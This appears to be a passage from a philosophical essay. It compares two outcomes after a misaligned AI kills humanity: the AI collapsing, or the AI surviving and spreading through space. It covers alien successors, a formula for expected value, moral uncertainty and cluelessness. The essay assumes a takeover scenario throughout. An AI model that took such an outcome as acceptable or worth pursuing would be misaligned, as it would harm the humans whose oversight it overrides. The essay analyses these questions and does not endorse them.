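Soares prefers aliens mainly because evolution would have shaped them as it shaped us. They too would have had to pass on their genes, and they would probably have lived in societies. He thinks people care about strangers because our ancestors needed allies outside their families, couldn't calculate exactly which kindnesses would benefit them, and changed too quickly for evolution to remove the generous impulses that didn't. Some aliens may have had a similar history. A company that trains an AI instead selects for whatever makes it clever as soon as possible, and Soares expects the resulting aims to have much less in common with ours.

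He also thinks aliens are more likely than AIs to be conscious. In his view, intelligence doesn't require consciousness. He imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe until a chosen result occurs. If that result were a universe full of paperclips, the machine would produce one, defeating every attempt to stop it, without thinking or feeling anything. So he takes human consciousness to be a fairly accidental product of our history, which other evolved creatures may share but AIs probably don't. He gives odds of only 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are conscious, and adds that there is perhaps a one in four chance that his thinking about this contains huge mistakes. He thinks it about 90% likely that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious.

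These odds make Soares's ranking hard to combine with the total view. He guesses that the most common kind of alien feels nothing but has a fascinating history and a complicated culture, and he thinks people might decide on reflection that such aliens were worth having. On the total view, only welfare counts, so a galaxy of unfeeling aliens is worth no more than a galaxy of paperclips unless the aliens create other beings who can feel. *v* could therefore be much smaller than it is for Soares, although the AI's own *a* would also be about zero if he is right about machines.

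### Doubts about the aliens

The aliens might be cruel. Soares accepts that humans are conscious and sometimes sadistic, and that we can't learn much about aliens from humans alone. He points out that the very worst futures, like the very best, probably come from conscious creatures who care about some of the same things we do. He still guesses that aliens we would rather did not exist are fairly rare.

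That guess will not reassure someone with a suffering-focused view. Even fairly kind aliens might have workers who suffer, or take wild animals to other planets. An AI that felt nothing, created nobody who could feel, and filled the galaxies with paperclips would prevent this suffering by getting there first. On this view, displacing aliens counts in favour of AI succession, and the failure of such an AI is bad because it leaves the resources to civilizations that might cause suffering.

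Aliens may also be less kind than Soares's ranking suggests at first. His median guess is that many species would trade with us only grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, as crippled human survivors would be, while a smaller number would be friendly. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter takes Yudkowsky's view to be that so many accidents made humans kind that aliens have perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AIs made by machine learning have almost none. Aliens still rank above AIs on that estimate, but the value of the other 95% of aliens would depend on whether unkind creatures can live good lives among themselves.

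The first civilizations to reach an empty galaxy are likely to come from whichever group spreads fastest, so the arrivals won't be a random sample of civilizations. A gentle species that preferred to stay at home, for example, would leave our galaxies to others. Hanson and colleagues point out that when groups compete to expand, their members' motives mostly don't affect which group wins.

Some of the newcomers might also be misaligned AIs that destroyed the aliens who made them. Suppose, following Soares's guess, that a third of them are, and that these AIs use galaxies no better than ours would. If newcomers would have used every galaxy, joint collapse is then better by two thirds of *v* − *a* per galaxy. The possibility of alien AIs reduces the advantage of joint collapse but doesn't eliminate it, as long as the remaining newcomers use galaxies better than our AI would.

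The more serious doubt is whether aliens would be better than the AI. As Barnett stresses, an AI learns from human writing, which an alien species would not have read. The AI can learn kindness from people who are already kind, without repeating the accidents that made them so, though it could still understand kindness without caring about it.

This AI destroyed humanity, which lowers the estimate of *a*. That doesn't settle the ranking by itself, because we have no record of how expanding aliens treat the species they meet. Someone who thinks that the AI might still create happy beings and that most aliens are unconscious could reasonably reverse Soares's order.

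### What other civilizations might want

Bostrom has argued that other civilizations' preferences may matter in their own right, apart from what those civilizations would do with the galaxies. He thinks there may be a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful beings whose wishes or agreements set norms at the largest scale. Its members might be advanced civilizations elsewhere, or the makers of a simulation we live in. If it exists, he thinks we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build AI that respects its norms. Caring only about humans might then be selfish, like moving to a town and ignoring everyone who already lives there.

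This argument could count for or against a misaligned AI's survival. If the host objects to an AI that killed its makers and then claimed every galaxy it could reach, joint collapse would spare the neighbours a dangerous newcomer. But an AI with worthless aims might still keep agreements, including the trades without contact that Neyman's readers discussed, and the host could prefer a reliable partner to an empty region. We don't know whether a host exists, let alone which of these it would want, so the argument gives little reason to favour either outcome.

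Someone who accepts the person-affecting principle would have to count members of other civilizations among the AI's possible victims. On Hanson's estimates, many expanding civilizations already exist, and their members could be worse off if the AI reached their borders and took galaxies they were counting on or started a war.

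## Comparing the two outcomes with numbers

If an AI destroys humanity and then fails, the reachable resources could go to human survivors who rebuild, a new intelligent species on Earth, or civilizations from elsewhere. On the total view, joint collapse is better than AI succession if these successors would, on average, do more good than the AI would have. Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that animal, alien and AI successors might do worse than people, so it helps to compare each with a human future.

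### The formula

Let 0 be the value of reachable resources that nobody ever uses, and 1 the average value of a future under human control. The value of joint collapse is then

*q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × [*e* × *n* + (1 − *e*) × *s* × *a*]

and the value of AI succession is *A*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| *q* | The chance that human survivors rebuild an advanced civilization |
| *h* | The value of the future if they do |
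| *e* | The chance that a new species on Earth builds one, if no survivors do |
| *n* | The value of the future if it does |
| *s* | The share of the AI's region that civilizations from elsewhere would use, if nobody from Earth does |
| *a* | The average value of what they would do with it |
| *A* | The average value of what the AI would do with the region |

(Here *s* and *a* replace the earlier *f* and *v*, and the AI's own value is now the capital *A*.)

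In the formula, survivors get the first chance, a new species gets the next if the survivors fail, and aliens take their share if Earth stays empty. Anything still unused adds 0. In reality, these heirs might overlap, so *h* and *n* have to cover everything that happens in the region, including what aliens do with galaxies that nobody from Earth reaches.

AI succession is better only if *A* is greater than the total value of joint collapse, so a positive *A* isn't enough. One participant in *Worse than an unaligned AGI*, a discussion on LessWrong, would rather have the chance of a decent alien civilization than a paperclip-making AI that kept humanity's memories. Someone could share that preference and still think the memories were worth something.

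### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose no survivors rebuild, so *q* is 0. A new species has a 10% chance of building a civilization, with a future half as good as a human one. Otherwise, aliens use 30% of the region, also half as well as people would. The new species adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the aliens add 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135, so joint collapse is worth 0.185.

Now suppose survivors have a 20% chance of rebuilding, with a future worth 0.8. Joint collapse is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.185 = 0.308. An AI future worth 0.25 is better than joint collapse in the first case and worse in the second. With these inputs, the two outcomes have equal value when the survivors' chance of rebuilding is about 11%.

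The table shows how some other changes affect the comparison with an AI future worth 0.25.

| Case | Joint collapse | Better outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No survivors rebuild | 0.185 | AI succession |
| The same, but no aliens ever come (*s* = 0) | 0.05 | AI succession |
| The same, but aliens use nearly everything (*s* = 0.9) | 0.455 | Joint collapse |
| Survivors have a 20% chance, *h* = 0.8 | 0.308 | Joint collapse |
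| The same, but *h* = 0.6 because they may build dangerous AI again | 0.268 | Joint collapse, barely |

An *A* of 0.25 is close to Christiano's guess about AIs that flourish on their own terms. One of Neyman's readers thought AI control was worth about a sixth as much as human control, ignoring trade. That puts *A* at about 0.17, which would make joint collapse slightly better even in the first case.

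*Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* considers what follows if other civilizations would take most of our resources anyway and use them about as well as we would. A companion post's title puts the share they would recover at 84% or more. If we take *s* as 0.84 and *a* as 1, and ignore heirs on Earth, joint collapse is worth 0.84. That is a loss of 0.16 compared with human control, while an AI future worth nothing loses 1, about six times as much. The 84% relies on a disputed decision theory under which our own decisions are evidence about what similar civilizations decide.

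If *A* is negative, joint collapse is usually the better outcome. For example, if the AI's future is worth −0.1, joint collapse is better by 0.285 in the first case. The exception is when the other heirs would also do harm. If the aliens' use of the region were worth −0.5 instead of 0.5, joint collapse would be worth 0.05 − 0.135 = −0.085, and an AI future worth −0.05 would be slightly better.

Since *A* is an average, a small chance of a terrible future could also pull it below 0.185, even if the AI's future would probably be better than joint collapse.

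### The ranking on each view

The formula fits the total view best. Someone with a strongly suffering-focused view may think a human future is worse than an empty universe, in which case they can't use it as the good end of the scale. Someone who cares about forests has to add the value of the living Earth, which the formula leaves out. The table shows the usual ranking on each view and what could change it.

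| View | Usual ranking | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | Joint collapse if the formula gives more than *A*, otherwise AI succession | Any large change in the inputs |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Joint collapse is better | The AI creates nobody who suffers, and keeps out aliens or ends wild animals' suffering |
| Human extinction alone | Equal if everyone dies in both | Different numbers of deaths, or a more painful way of dying |
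| Value of nature | Joint collapse is better | The AI protects the biosphere, or wrecks it before failing |
| Welcome of AI successors | AI succession is better | The AI feels nothing or never develops further |

People can hold more than one of these views, so it would be a mistake to count the five rows as separate votes. Someone might welcome AI successors, for example, because they hold the total view and expect *A* to be high.

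### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only what happens after the catastrophe, so it leaves out how people die. Adding the deaths would hardly change the result. If a score of 1 stood for only the 500 trillion future lives in Sagan's calculation, and each death counted as the loss of one life, a difference of four billion deaths would change the score by 0.000008. Many people will think this shows a flaw in the scale.

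The comparison also leaves out rights. In both outcomes, the AI violates the rights of everyone it kills, and in AI succession it may also rule the survivors without their consent for as long as they exist. Many people who believe in rights would say that no number of happy machines makes up for this. They also see rights mainly as limits on what anyone may do, so even a correct ranking of the outcomes would not give anyone permission to bring about the better one.

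If humanity has final value, the formula also leaves that out, which matters when some people survive. Ten million farmers who never rebuild count for nothing in the formula, and people who live under an AI count only through *A*, even though the human species still exists in both cases.

### Acting without knowing which view is right

Few people are certain of any view in the table. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the total view and 10% confident in a suffering-focused view. In the first example, AI succession is better by 0.065 on the total view, but joint collapse is better on the suffering-focused view.

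Going with whichever view seems most likely ignores the stakes. A person who is 51% sure an act is harmless and 49% sure it is murder should not treat it as harmless.

They could instead average over moral views, as we average over possible futures. In the example, joint collapse would then rank higher if the suffering-focused view's preference for it were stronger than 0.585, since 0.1 × 0.585 equals 0.9 × 0.065. But these numbers are fractions of the value that the total view assigns to a human future, and it is unclear how to express a suffering-focused preference on that scale.

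One way around this is to stretch or shrink each scale until the best and worst futures are equally far apart on both views. The scores below are invented.

| Future | Total view | Suffering-focused view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control | 1 | −3 |
| AI succession | 0.25 | −6 |
| Joint collapse | 0.185 | −2 |

On the total view, the best and worst futures differ in value by 0.815, and AI succession is better than joint collapse by about 8% of that range. On the suffering-focused view, joint collapse is better by the full range between that view's best and worst futures. Weighting each difference by confidence in the view gives about 7% in favor of AI succession and 10% in favor of joint collapse, so joint collapse ranks higher overall.

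But suppose we add a future full of misery to the list, worth −1 on the total view and −100 on the suffering-focused view. The distances grow to 2 and 98. AI succession now leads by about 3% on the total view, and joint collapse leads by about 4% on the suffering-focused view. Weighted by confidence, these leads become about 2.9% and 0.4%, so AI succession wins. It is hard to see why adding a future that is neither of the two outcomes being compared should reverse the answer.

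Bostrom has suggested imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to how much we believe it. The delegates bargain, so those who care little about one issue can concede it in exchange for support on others. In this example, the total view's delegates would have little reason to fight over 0.065. Imagining a parliament is helpful, but people can disagree about how the bargaining would go.

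### Whether the numbers mean anything

All of these methods need scores, and the scores depend on probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. In ordinary life, ignorance about the distant future may not matter much. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and that can change which children they conceive. One of those children might become a murderous dictator. But not helping her could just as easily lead to a dictator, so the two possibilities cancel when we calculate expected value.

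Greaves thinks other cases are harder. For example, if a charity's bed nets save children from malaria, this affects the future size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel. She calls this complex cluelessness: we have some reason to think that one act's unforeseeable effects would be much better, some reason to think that the other's would, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

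Comparing joint collapse with AI succession looks like a complex case. The AI learned from human writing, which suggests that it has some kindness, but it also killed everyone. Our early appearance in the universe suggests that aliens are on their way, but the origin of life may be so unlikely that there are none. None of this gives us a reason to set *s* at 0.3 instead of 0.6, and that change reverses the ranking in the example.

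Greaves explores the idea that in such cases we should use a set of probabilities at once. If *s* could be anything from 0 to 0.9, joint collapse is worth between 0.05 and 0.455 in the first example, and an AI future worth 0.25 falls inside that range. Suppose a donor can either make a misaligned AI less likely to spread through space or make a surviving AI kinder, and each project does more good for some values of *s*. A permissive rule allows the donor to choose either project, because neither is better on every probability in the set. A strict rule allows an option only if no other option is better on any probability in the set, so it rules out both.

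In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen considers what follows from the permissive rule. He concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that can take the long term seriously, acknowledge how deep our uncertainty is, and still support the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

DiGiovanni raises a further problem, which is that we can't properly assign probabilities to futures we have never thought of. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that we should allow for these futures explicitly, and that once we do, we can't compare our options by their total consequences. The formula has three kinds of heir because those are the ones people have thought of. Ideas such as trade between distant civilizations have already changed how some people value a misaligned AI, and other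 ideas may change it again.

His 2026 summary, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument*, breaks the argument into three premises. First, to prefer an action for its total consequences, we need to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all those consequences, would judge it better. Second, if our understanding is too coarse, we can't say what that idealised self would conclude. Third, our understanding of consequences across the whole universe is that coarse. DiGiovanni counts our understanding as too coarse when the answer depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. By this standard, we can still make sensible everyday decisions, because they depend on processes we understand much better.

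Even exact probabilities might not be enough to compare the two outcomes. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports probabilities for which the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. This can happen when the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes shrink too slowly as the outcomes become more extreme, so the average never settles on a number. If the AI's future were like this too, *A* would have no value to put in the formula. Wilkinson considers undefined expected values a serious problem for relying on expected value alone, because no real option would then count as better than any other.

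### Replies to cluelessness

DiGiovanni disputes the most direct reply, which is that the unknown good and bad effects cancel because we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the direction is different from having evidence that the two sides are exactly equal. We may have many hints that point in different directions and no clear way to combine them.

Others reject sets of probabilities. In a discussion of Mogensen's argument, a reader named Halstead says there are strong arguments for always using exact probabilities. One such argument is that a person who refuses to rank some options can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. DiGiovanni replies that this argument depends on an extra assumption about how choices at different times relate, which he finds much less plausible than his own premises.

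Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, also keeps exact probabilities but treats them as fragile, meaning further investigation could change them a lot. On this view, it is often sensible to study whatever matters most, even if it is hard to study. When assessing bed nets, he would rather learn more about how population size affects technological progress than measure malaria deaths more precisely, because the first question matters much more to the total value.

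The same approach can show which inputs to study here. Starting from the first example, with *h* at 0.8, raising each of these inputs by 0.1 has the following effect.

| Input raised by 0.1 | Change in the comparison |
| --- | --- |
| *A*, the value of the AI's future | 0.100 towards AI succession |
| *q*, the chance that survivors rebuild | 0.062 towards joint collapse |
| *s*, the share that aliens would use | 0.045 towards joint collapse |
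| *n*, the value of a new species' future | 0.010 towards joint collapse |

Research into what aims AIs acquire would therefore be more useful than research into what intelligent lizards might want, if both could reduce our uncertainty by the same amount. This conclusion still depends on the starting numbers, but a fairly wide range of them would support it. DiGiovanni would doubt that our starting numbers are accurate enough to justify even this conclusion.

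*A case for ignoring unawareness* offers a practical reply. It starts from the thought that if cluelessness gives us no reason to choose any action over another, we may as well assume that it is false, since we lose nothing if we are wrong. DiGiovanni responds that we can have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, which would matter more if total consequences gave us no guidance. Whether to follow those reasons or bet on the consequences is another question about moral uncertainty, and one participant in the debate admitted having no idea how to compare them.

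In August 2026, an online competition invited people to attack DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the judges awarded prizes but had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so this is better evidence of how firmly they hold their view than of whether it is right.

Elliott Thornley, the winner, argues in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* that we can justify some preferences even when we use a set of probability assignments instead of just one. Suppose one project scores 1 under one assignment and 0 under another, a second project scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 under both. Flipping a coin between the first two gives an expected score of 0.5 under both assignments, so we should prefer the coin flip to the third project. Real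 projects like the third are much harder to find, and a reply in the comments under the essay concedes that one proposed test for finding them doesn't work. In comments published in *Results*, one judge added that being best under a single probability assignment is very weak support for an action, and was reluctant to let it override other plausible moral views.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, thinks preferences should come in degrees. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If joint collapse is worth between 0.05 and 0.45, and AI succession between −0.4 and 0.6, the midpoints are 0.25 and 0.1 and the half-widths are 0.2 and 0.5. The score is 0.15 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.21, a weak preference for joint collapse. A score of 1 would mean the ranges no longer overlapped. One judge objected that the ends of such ranges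 are themselves hopelessly vague. Lowering the bottom of the AI's range from −0.4 to −1 would roughly double the score, and nobody could say which figure was right.

The other second-place essay defends a form of bracketing, setting aside the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. If we could set aside the whole far future, the choice between joint collapse and AI succession would depend on how many people die, how they die and how any survivors live. The judges doubted that we could separate the effects so cleanly. An act can seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we would still not know how to weigh one group against the other.
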